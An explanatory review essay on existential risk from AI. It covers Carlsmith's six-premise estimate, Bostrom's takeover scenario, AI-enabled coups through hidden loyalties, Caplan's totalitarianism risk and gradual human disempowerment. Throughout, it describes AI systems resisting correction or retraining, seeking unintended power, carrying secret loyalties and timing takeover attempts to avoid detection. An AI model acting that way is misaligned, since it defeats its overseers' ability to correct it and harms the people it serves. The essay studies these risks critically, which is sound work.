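The same reasoning explains why a system might resist correction. Suppose a system plans its actions to prove as many theorems as possible, and its engineers propose to retrain it to write poetry. If the system judges the proposal by its current goal, it has a reason to resist it, because a system that writes poetry will prove fewer theorems. A poetry-writing system would have the same reason to resist being retrained to prove theorems. A system with the wrong goal can therefore have a reason to stop people from correcting that goal.

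Most malfunctions would not lead to a takeover. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns but sends power to only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but engineers can repair the fault, and humanity's future is safe. The system would be far more dangerous if it also tried to acquire resources that its designers never meant it to have, or resisted being removed. It would then be working against the people trying to fix it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

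A simple experiment provides some evidence for the claim. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects, because whoever controlled them tended to win. Carlsmith admits that it's unclear how much planning the players did. The designers also seem to have built the game to see whether tool use would emerge, so it tells us little about systems whose designers try to discourage them from grabbing resources.

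A common objection is that many intelligent people show no interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends heavily on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, since the effort is huge and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Someone far more capable than everyone around them would find many kinds of power as easy to get as that cheque. Other critics think that humans want power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems won't share that history. This misses the argument, which is that power is useful for reaching goals, whether or not a system has inherited a drive for it.

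A stronger version of the evolutionary objection is that AI developers, unlike evolution, can try to produce systems that don't seek power, and training might produce systems that don't consider plans involving unauthorised power. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but calls it a "delicate dance", because the system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power is useful and still consistently ignore that fact.

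Bales is more sceptical. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some steps of the argument and partly because he expects people to act on the risk. He also concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is still speculative. A system that seeks a little more computing power for a task is a minor problem, so anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain why the system would keep seeking power until humans could not regain control.

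### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith set out the worry as a chain of six premises and gave each a probability. The premises concern what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

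Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies them as it goes along.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability (2021) | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
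| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The argument depends heavily on the third premise. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek unintended power in any situation. But to be safe in practice, a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually encounters. He could imagine developers achieving that by training strongly against visible misbehaviour and limiting what a system can do. They would also have ordinary commercial and legal reasons not to release something dangerous.

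He uses a story about chimpanzees to explain why people might release it anyway. Scientists engineer chimps much cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they work for food and entertainment. The chimps can design vaccines and win elections, but they have no particular wish to help anyone, and would take power if it got them more food. Keeping them locked up is easy until a pandemic, when somebody will want a vaccine badly enough to take a risk. Anyone who refuses to use the chimps will lose business, elections or wars to people who do. The pressure exists even if everyone knows the danger, and it increases with the number of people who can build such systems, because one careless group may be enough.

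A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far less than the end of human influence. Carlsmith therefore gave the fifth premise only 40 per cent, even assuming that the first four had come true. Nate Soares, who reviewed the report and was much more pessimistic, thought that few systems would be capable enough to cause a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so the step from the fourth premise to the fifth would be quite short. Much of this disagreement is about how fast capabilities would rise, and whether people would get the chance to react after the first very costly failure and before a final one.

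These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith published them in April 2021, when he was still using GPT-3 as his example of a current system. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but he did not publish new figures for the six premises with that update. Faster AI progress alone would not explain the increase, because even if the first two premises were certain, his original figures for the other four would give just under 10 per cent. He must also have become more worried about the later premises, or about scenarios outside the list.

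*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later recast the premises as a related set of claims. It separates misaligned goals from power-seeking, so evidence that a system has learned the wrong goal doesn't automatically count as evidence that it will seek power. It also includes situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in real use. The change is helpful because researchers can test some of these claims on existing systems without having to forecast what will happen by 2070.

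### Does multiplying the steps mislead?

Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps gives a small number, so a writer could make almost any future look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Six steps at 80 per cent each give a combined probability of 26 per cent, and six at 50 per cent each give less than 2 per cent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made this complaint in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination in 2016 and gave each a 50 per cent chance. After Trump had done the first four, that method implied a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. In a passage reproduced in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver had kept picturing the Trump of his original forecast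 when he should have pictured a candidate who had already beaten expectations four times.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People find this hard to imagine, and the error is large when several steps share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three bad steps has a 90 per cent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who ignores the connection will give every step 50 per cent and conclude that all three have a 12.5 per cent chance of happening. The correct answer is about 36.5 per cent, because the first bad step is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the other two much more likely.

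Carlsmith knew about the criticism and tried to allow for it. He says he raised the fourth premise's probability a lot because it assumes the second and third, though nobody can check whether he raised it enough. He also tried a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is weak reassurance, because he chose the numbers to make the versions agree.

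A catastrophe might also happen even if some of the six premises are false. For instance, a laboratory could build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound for takeover by power-seeking AI, and has said he might add a percentage point or two for such cases. However, a one-step forecast can rest on just as many unstated assumptions, so avoiding multiplication doesn't remove the difficulty.

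His sensitivity tests show how uncertain the 5 per cent estimate is. When he used low and high values that he found plausible, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The list of premises is more useful than the total, because two people who disagree about AI takeover can use it to find which step they disagree about.

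### Would a takeover be permanent?

Bostrom and Carlsmith expect a successful AI takeover to last for much the same reasons that they expect AI systems to attempt one. A system that resisted correction before it gained power would have the same motive afterwards, because losing power or having its goals changed would still make its current goals harder to achieve. It would also be better able to resist. Humans would have lost while they still controlled the armies, factories and power stations, and would have to win these back from a much weaker position. This explains why humans might fail to reverse a takeover in the first years, but a takeover lasting millions of years requires further assumptions about technology and institutions.

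An AI system's motive for taking control is less certain than its ability to do so. A system with a limited goal, such as finishing a particular calculation, might have no use for power once it had finished. Even a system with an unlimited goal would face its own version of the alignment problem whenever it built a more capable successor. If it failed to solve that problem, the successor would take control and pursue different goals. Control would not return to humans unless the successor happened to want that.

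Bostrom's story ends with a singleton, a single agent in control of the world, but Carlsmith thinks humans could permanently lose control without one. Chimpanzees are powerless today even though no single person or institution rules the world. If most of the leading AI systems sought power in unintended ways and drove most scientific and economic growth, humans would be in a weak position even if the systems competed fiercely with each other.

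However, competition changes the reason the loss would be permanent. A singleton can block a human recovery by itself, whereas in a divided world one AI faction might help humans in order to weaken another. People have often gained rights because rival rulers needed their military service, taxes or votes. Bales points out that whether AI systems would ally with humans depends partly on whether humans have anything to offer. Humans could bargain if they still ran important industries, but not if they depended on machines for everything.

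The risk also depends on whether all the systems are misaligned, because humans could use reliable ones to detect and contain the others. Carlsmith worries that safe systems may be slower or more expensive than unsafe ones, which would put the people who use them at a disadvantage. He also considers a compromise in which humans share power with systems they can't remove, but doubts that it would be stable, since the systems would still have reasons to seek more power.

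If a first takeover attempt fails, humans remain in control and have been warned. They can then withdraw products, pass laws and ban some kinds of AI system. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that societies have largely refused to clone humans. A frightening enough failure might make possible a worldwide agreement that nobody would consider today.

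But people can understand a danger for a long time without removing it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus about climate change by the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. With AI, warnings might also become rarer as systems become more capable. A period without warnings could mean that developers have solved the problem, or that the systems have become better at judging when a takeover attempt would fail. People would have time to investigate which it is if progress is slow, but might have only a few months if it is very fast.

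The argument for permanence is about takeovers that succeed, so a failed first attempt does not disprove it, though it weakens Bostrom's picture of a single decisive moment. Humanity may face a series of attempts and must stop every one, but it can use each failed takeover to make the next attempt harder.

### How a few people could seize power

The scenarios so far assume that the AI systems pursue goals their designers did not intend. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers systems that fully obey someone who wants to seize power.

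Every ruler needs the help of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to give it. Such refusals have sometimes stopped coups. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of the security forces refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

AI could remove this check by doing the work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coup requires twenty commanders to obey, and each decides independently with a 90 per cent chance of obeying. All twenty would obey only about 12 per cent of the time. If twenty copies of one AI system replaced them, and that system had a 90 per cent chance of obeying, all twenty would obey 90 per cent of the time, because the copies would all make the same decision. The real difference would be smaller, because commanders watch what the others do and so do not decide independently. Uniformity could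 also protect a country, because if developers reliably trained the system to refuse unlawful orders, all twenty copies would refuse.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Davidson, argues that democracy developed partly because industrial countries needed educated and informed citizens to use new technology and keep up with their rivals. If AGI can do the citizens' work, governments will have less reason to keep them educated, healthy or free. This change could happen slowly without anyone planning it, whereas the coup argument is about someone who deliberately uses it to seize power.

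*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three risk factors.

- *AI workforces loyal to one leader.* A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to him personally, when they ought to answer to the law or to an office that he holds temporarily. He would no longer have to persuade anyone that his orders were legitimate.
- *Hidden loyalties.* Someone involved in developing a system could make it secretly serve one person. The army or government that adopted it would believe that it served them. If AI systems later helped to build their own successors, the loyalty might spread to systems whose human developers knew nothing about it.
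- *Exclusive access to decisive capabilities.* A few people at a company or in a government might control AI systems that are much better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy or cyber operations. Automated AI research makes this more likely, because a project whose systems do the research can pull away from its competitors quickly.

The third of these is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, except that people hold it. It also makes safety policy harder to set. Carlsmith's argument gives a reason to limit the number of groups that can build the most capable systems, since every extra group adds to the chance that one will be careless. But if only one group can build them, a few people have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

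*AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), the interview with Davidson, describes three forms such a seizure could take. Plotters could subvert an existing army, or a private group could build its own armed forces. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the checks on his power while staying in office. This last form might be hard to recognise as a coup, because every step could have some legal justification and tanks might never appear on the streets.

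A coup in one country would not automatically disempower humanity. The new dictator would still face other countries, and many national dictatorships have fallen. To rule the world, he would need to seize a country far enough ahead in AI to dominate the rest, or have allies who seized power in other countries. It is therefore easier to accept that a coup could happen than that one could become global and permanent.

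### Caplan and the totalitarian threat

People worried about lasting world dictatorship before AI became the main reason for concern. The economist Bryan Caplan examined the risk in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In an extract from the draft, published on Econlib in 2005, he asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were inherently short-lived or just unlucky. If such regimes are inherently short-lived, totalitarianism probably doesn't belong among the global catastrophic risks, but if they were unlucky, a future regime could learn from them and last indefinitely.

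His answer centres on succession. A regime survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it, so it has to protect them from demoralising ideas. But a regime with free neighbours must also keep up with them, which exposes its future leaders to the outside world. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger was anything that made succession easier. One of his examples, which he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, is a regime that defends itself through genetic testing instead of searching for sceptical thoughts, since political orientation has a significant genetic component. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Clare (2024) suggests that AI could ease succession more directly, by preserving a regime's aims in a system that does not die.

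World government is the political half of the danger, since it would leave no free neighbouring countries. Caplan's scenario is uncomfortable for people who study existential risk, because in it countries unite out of exaggerated fear of other disasters, and the union becomes totalitarian. He thought this union could be a greater threat than the disasters it was supposed to prevent.

In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan put a 5 per cent probability on a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand, and said that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. Carlsmith's original total was also 5 per cent, but it covered about 50 years rather than a thousand. Caplan's figure comes to roughly half a per cent per century if the risk is spread evenly. A regime that fell after a thousand years would also not count as permanent in existential-risk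 research, however terrible it was for the forty or so generations who lived under it.

### One kind of catastrophe or two?

A permanent world dictatorship and a permanent AI takeover can both be existential catastrophes, but researchers often study them separately. Carlsmith excludes cases in which AI empowers the wrong people from his estimate. Bales also sets these cases aside in his analysis of takeover, although he thinks they deserve attention.

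Alignment affects AI takeover and takeover by a small group differently, which is the best reason to separate them. If developers learn to make AI systems do exactly what their owner wants, those systems will not take over on their own initiative, but the owner will have the obedient workforce that a coup requires. Someone who worries only about AI takeover might regard that as success. Protecting against both requires systems that also refuse some of their owner's orders, and people then have to agree on which ones.

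In other respects the routes are hard to tell apart. A system with a hidden loyalty and a system with unintended goals both behave well while serving an aim their users don't know about. Methods for discovering a system's real goals should therefore help against both. Keeping humans in important military and government jobs also makes both kinds of takeover harder.

A reader who replied to *AI-Enabled Coups* on the discussion site LessWrong argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make a takeover by the AI systems themselves much easier. The plotter would have to trust the systems to seize power for him, and could not easily have other people supervise them. If the systems then kept the power, nobody would be able to stop them, including the plotter, though it would be some evidence that alignment had worked if they handed it over to him.

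## Gradual loss: displacement from the economy, culture and the state

The plotter in that example would lose power because he had handed his work to machines that did it better than his human supporters could. Firms, governments and ordinary people might hand over their work for the same reason, even if nobody planned to seize power and every machine did what its owner asked. Researchers use the term gradual disempowerment for this erosion of human influence as AI replaces people across society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it could become permanent even if AI improves only in small steps. The process is gradual in the sense that no single event settles the outcome, but it could still be quick by historical standards.

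### Earlier accounts of slow failure

Kulveit and colleagues trace the idea to Bostrom's "whimper", the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary competition. Bostrom thought this might take a long time, but that choices made soon could determine whether it begins.

A small difference in growth can drive such a process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some organisations spend part of their income on art, leisure and the care of their members and grow by 2 per cent a year, while others reinvest everything and grow by 3 per cent. If the reinvesting organisations start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, they will hold half of it after about 470 years and over 99 per cent after 1,000, without using force. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined that competition could eventually eliminate consciousness, leaving a thriving economy that he compared to a Disneyland without children.

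The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to machine learning in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure, which often differs from what they want. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime, for example, might find it easier to discourage reports than to prevent crimes. If every institution improved its figures this way, society could go badly wrong while its statistics looked excellent. Christiano thought catastrophe would probably not come from a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. But he did not expect failure to be slow throughout, because he thought training could also produce systems that tend to expand their own influence, and these could eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

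Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wrote several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he blames processes that continue regardless of who takes part. A definition circulated by Oregon State University's AI alignment reading group describes them as "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of the process". Critch's most obvious examples are wars and economies. If one arms manufacturer closes for moral reasons, its competitors fill the orders.

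Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later described a "production web", in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote. Companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals are faster. Eventually the automated companies supply each other with everything they need. They then have no commercial reason to protect people, who are no longer useful to them as workers or customers.

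The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts *decisive* risks, in which an abrupt event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe, with *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario: manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

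*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a small precedent. Automated trading had spread through American stock markets over several years. Then one very large sell order, and the reactions of trading algorithms to it, wiped out almost $1 trillion of market value in minutes. The crash shows that dependence that builds slowly can lead to sudden failure, but it is no evidence that the failure would last, because prices rebounded within half an hour.

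In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society visibly breaks down. Kulveit and his co-authors describe one in which it may seem to work better than ever.

### What keeps institutions serving people

Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
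3. If the systems come to need people less, both forms of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If misalignment grows across all of them, humans will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, which would be an existential catastrophe.

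Explicit control is easy to see, as when voters remove a government or customers boycott a company to change what it does. Implicit control works even when nobody is trying to change anything. A government that wants good hospitals must keep its nurses healthy, trained and willing to turn up, whatever it thinks of them. Kulveit and colleagues believe that implicit control accounts for most of people's influence over institutions, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

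The paper makes its first claim without saying that present institutions are just. It acknowledges that governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. It argues that even these governments relied on people, and that this reliance left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that could not meet basic needs.

History supports only a weak version of the claim that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Plantation slavery depended completely on the labour of enslaved people and still lasted for centuries. Dependence gives an institution a reason to keep enough people alive and working, but not to treat them well. The implicit control people have through this dependence may therefore limit how badly things can go, and losing it would matter a great deal. But much of what people value about modern societies comes from explicit control,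 built up through long political struggles.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. These figures overlap because the first measures who buys the output and the second measures who earns money by producing it. Kulveit and colleagues take them to show that the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer with coffee mainly to earn a living, and she can pay them mainly because someone needs her work.

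Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks the machines could not do. The steady labour share is good evidence that people can adapt to this kind of change, but much weaker evidence that they could adapt to AI that could also do the new tasks. If wages then fell, workers would lose the power to strike and, without some other income, most of their power as customers.

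A firm might automate even if its managers disliked the consequences. AI systems can work continuously, and copying one costs far less than training another person. Employers must pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but few comparable rules apply to AI. A firm that requires human approval for every decision may also be too slow to compete.

Expecting automation can speed it up. If students believe AI will soon do most accounting, fewer will train as accountants, and the resulting shortage will give firms another reason to automate. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

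Wages might not give much warning. The paper includes a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. As long as some essential tasks need people, better machines can make those people's work more valuable. Once few such tasks remain, too many workers compete for them. A decade of rising pay could therefore occur either in a safe future or in the early part of this path.

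### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to cover beliefs, customs, values, art and media, and they treat it as evolving. Recipes, religions and rumours compete for attention, and the ones people copy survive. Some spread because they help people, as a good farming method does, and others because they exploit human weaknesses, as a chain letter does. Both kinds need people to carry them on, which limits the harm they can do, because a community with ruinous customs tends to lose out to its neighbours, and the customs disappear with it.

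AI could weaken this limit because it can write, recommend and consume cultural material. Ideas might then spread because AI systems reproduce them easily, whether or not the ideas benefit people. The paper's example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted its replies, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting.

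Sydney is a fairly weak example of culture escaping human control. It did little harm, and it spread because people found it fascinating. Companies now usually adjust their products to suppress it, so the case is at least as good an example of human correction as of cultural drift.

AI could produce and test persuasive material much faster than people learn to resist it, even if human taste still decided what succeeded. Societies took decades to learn how to deal with spam and the side effects of social media. Many people may also prefer AI companions, teachers and therapists, which can offer endless patience. That choice could be reasonable for each person and still leave people with less influence over what their friends and children believe.

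Culture also shapes the preferences that people use to judge it, so a loss of influence over culture could be harder to notice than hunger in a failing economy. If AI-made culture slowly changed what people wanted, they might be satisfied with the result, and surveys of their satisfaction would not detect the loss.

### The state

Like 80,000 Hours, Kulveit and colleagues think that states extended education and political rights largely because they needed their citizens. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, and add that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law because they had to, and that this investment helped bring about democracy two generations later.

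If most tax revenue came from AI profits, a government would lose less money by neglecting its citizens. If machines did most of the policing, the government would depend less on the obedience of human officers, and could predict and stop protests more easily. AI might also draft and interpret laws, which could become so complicated that citizens needed AI to know which rules applied to them. Elected politicians might also need AI to tell them what the law was and how to change it.

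Rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue, are the closest existing comparison. In many of them, people take less part in politics because they pay little tax, and the rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a government has another source of money. The comparison is limited, though, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, officials and engineers. No state has ever been able to do without its people altogether, so there is no precedent for how one would treat them.

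Governments might automate despite the danger because their rivals are doing so. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and co-authors, who concluded in a 2024 paper on competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence while their lives improved. The paper calls this relative disempowerment and distinguishes it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

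| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but direct a shrinking share of resources | AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and materials |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the edge of a mostly machine-made culture | People can't understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them for purposes that are not theirs |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but votes change little | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat |

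A hypothetical example shows how relative and absolute disempowerment can differ. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of an economy of size 100, which then grows to 10,000 while their share falls to 3 per cent. They now control 300 units instead of 90, so they are more than three times as rich but have almost no say over the economy as a whole. If AI-run firms have meanwhile bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, people can buy only a third as much of these as before. Their disempowerment is then absolute as well as relative for these necessities, even if films, medical advice and conversation cost almost nothing.

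Kulveit and colleagues suggest comparing relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists use modern tools to produce remarkable work and reach a wide audience, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states where they live.

The paper counts relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level. As with the comfortable, powerless world described earlier, that judgement depends on the value of whatever replaces human choices. Absolute disempowerment is easier to call a catastrophe, but it is a more extreme prediction.

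### How losing influence in one place leads to losing it elsewhere

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state can work against people as well as protect them. The state can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain the state, but tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

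In a hypothetical example, a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI, and every AI system it uses does exactly what the company wants. Its profits rise, and it spends some of them on lobbying against a rule that would require a human in every cab, and on advertisements that present driverless lorries as safe and modern. The drivers' union would have fought back, but it has lost most of its members and their fees. The government now collects more tax from the company than it ever did from the drivers and worries that the company will move abroad, so it drops the rule. When the company goes on to replace its mechanics, clerks and managers, it faces a weaker union, a friendlier government and a public that has got used to automation.

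Such a loop need not run until nobody has a job. Suppose that automating 1 per cent of jobs shifts enough money and influence to allow firms to automate a further g per cent, which in turn allows another g² per cent, and so on. If g is less than 1, the total is

total automated = 1% × 1/(1 − g).

With g at 0.5 the process stops at 2 per cent of jobs, and with g at 0.9 it stops at 10 per cent. If g is below 1, the process always stops on its own; otherwise it continues until something else stops it. The paper gives good reasons to think that g is above zero, but it doesn't estimate g, and its argument holds only if g is high and stays high as people begin to object.

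Attempts to help may also move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income, that makes up for lost wages, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it, and the government can use their income to pressure them. Similarly, a government that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they see and hear. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution would make people rely even more on the state staying aligned with their interests, at a time when it has fewer reasons to, though they do not conclude that redistribution is a mistake.

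### From declining influence to permanent loss

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from a decline in human influence to a decline past a point of no return. The reasons to expect a decline don't establish that it would go that far, and the paper lists the location of any such point among its open research questions.

The paper's main argument for irreversibility is that people's power to reverse the process depends on their being needed. A strike works only if the employer needs workers, and a tax revolt works only if the government needs the money. People also can't repair a legal system or a financial market that has become too complex for them to understand.

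But people who are not needed can keep a lot of power. Pensioners in most democracies do little paid work, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. This is partly because pensioners vote and human officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and partly because most younger people expect to retire one day. The example suggests that laws can protect people who produce little as long as the people who enforce those laws are willing to do so. It does not show what would happen if machines enforced them.

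The order in which AI takes over different jobs also matters. If it automates office work long before it can maintain power stations, mines and chip factories, the people who do that physical work could shut the whole system down. They would lose this power once robots could do their jobs. Even before then, using it might do great harm if everyone's food supply depended on the same machines.

Obedient AI systems could also leave only a few people with influence, as in a coup. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the owners also stopped directing their systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because close supervision would be too slow and AI labour would operate on a scale people could not follow. It is much less clear whether owners would give up control of the goals as well as the details. A shareholder who does not understand a company's daily decisions can still demand a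 dividend, and may be able to replace the management if it stops paying.

One proposed mechanism for irreversibility is short-sighted policy. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that information systems that compete for attention will prioritize visible crises over slow structural problems. Governments then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI, and with less practice they become worse at judging its recommendations. By the time they want to take decisions back, they no longer have the people to do it, and rebuilding that capacity would take years of spending with few visible results. The values written into the systems at the start would also be hard to revise, even if public morality had changed.

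Sahoo represents this with a simple equation:

C_{t+1} = C_t × (1 − δD_t − αU_t)

C is the human capacity to contest AI decisions, D is the share of decisions that AI makes, and U is 1 in years when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the rates of decline, δ and α, at 8 and 9 per cent a year. If AI makes every decision and people never use their capacity to contest them, they lose 17 per cent of it each year and have about 6 per cent left after 15 years. Sahoo reports that the capacity becomes too low to recover after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years if the rates are varied.

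These dates deserve little weight because the equation allows capacity only to stay level or fall, whereas real governments can hire and train people. Sahoo also cites a fall in US federal spending on prevention, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, but this happened without AGI, and the figures depend heavily on what counts as prevention. The paper describes the 2007 figure as about 86 per cent of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the federal budget that year was over $2.5 trillion.

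The mechanism is still plausible without the numbers, because skills fade when people stop using them. As remedies, Sahoo proposes protected budgets for long-term work and a requirement that people make certain important decisions themselves, even if AI would be faster.

### Would aligned AI advisers protect people?

If everyone had an AI adviser that really served their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them act. People have rarely had such help, so past failures to cooperate may be a poor guide to the future. This is a serious objection to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

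Their best reply is that good advice to each person can still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose ten countries are deciding whether to let AI run their armed forces. Each country that does so gains 10 points of security but makes all ten, including itself, 2 points less safe. An honest adviser would tell each government that it gains 8 points whatever the others do. If all ten follow this advice, each gains 10 points and loses 20, so they all end up 10 points worse off.

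However, a good adviser would notice the trap too. It could propose a treaty, help verify it, and find terms that human diplomats had missed. So the disagreement is partly about whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone involved becomes more capable. Better advisers could make promises easier to check, but they could also find new ways to cheat or make credible threats. The paper does not settle this, and its own suggestions for keeping people influential include AI delegates.

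The advisers could do much more if they warned people early and helped them organise while they still had leverage because employers and governments needed them. Large companies and governments might also be able to afford far better advisers than most citizens could.

### Could people live from capital?

People who lose their wages might live on income from shares, land or a public investment fund. If AI makes the economy grow very fast, even a small holding could make someone rich. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership and redistribution could keep people prosperous, but doubt that these would preserve human influence.

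Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025) argues that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid technological growth. The English landed aristocracy was in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a reasonable example of relative disempowerment, since many aristocrats remained rich for generations. It is a less convincing precedent for humans losing power to machines, because the entrepreneurs were people too and landowners could keep up to some extent by investing in the new industries.

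Human investors could fall behind AI-run organisations even if they avoided backing the wrong industry by owning a share of everything, because they must live on some of the proceeds. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year, AI-run organisations reinvest everything, and human owners spend enough that their wealth grows by only 15 per cent. After 50 years the human owners are about 1,000 times richer, but their wealth relative to that of the AI-run organisations has fallen to about 12 per cent of its starting level.

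This calculation works only if some capital belongs to organisations that no human effectively owns. If people own all of it, their spending can shift wealth between people but not reduce the human share. Much of the dispute is therefore about ownership. Laws could forbid AI systems to own assets, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar restrictions. The laws would have to cover companies that have human shareholders on paper but ignore them in practice.

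Property rights also depend on enforcement. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, whose work the paper cites, consider a future in which people become too weak to defend their property rights. In that case, capital can't replace political influence, because its owners need political influence to keep it. Many people would also have no capital to rely on when their wages disappeared, unless governments had given them some while governments still had reason to care about their votes.

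### Would people resist?

Jedlička argues that these scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In his reading, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only reinforcing feedback, in which each change makes the next more likely, and omit balancing feedback, in which a change provokes opposition that slows or reverses it. People in their scenarios stay passive while institutions drift away from them. In terms of the haulage example, he expects angry drivers to bring g down.

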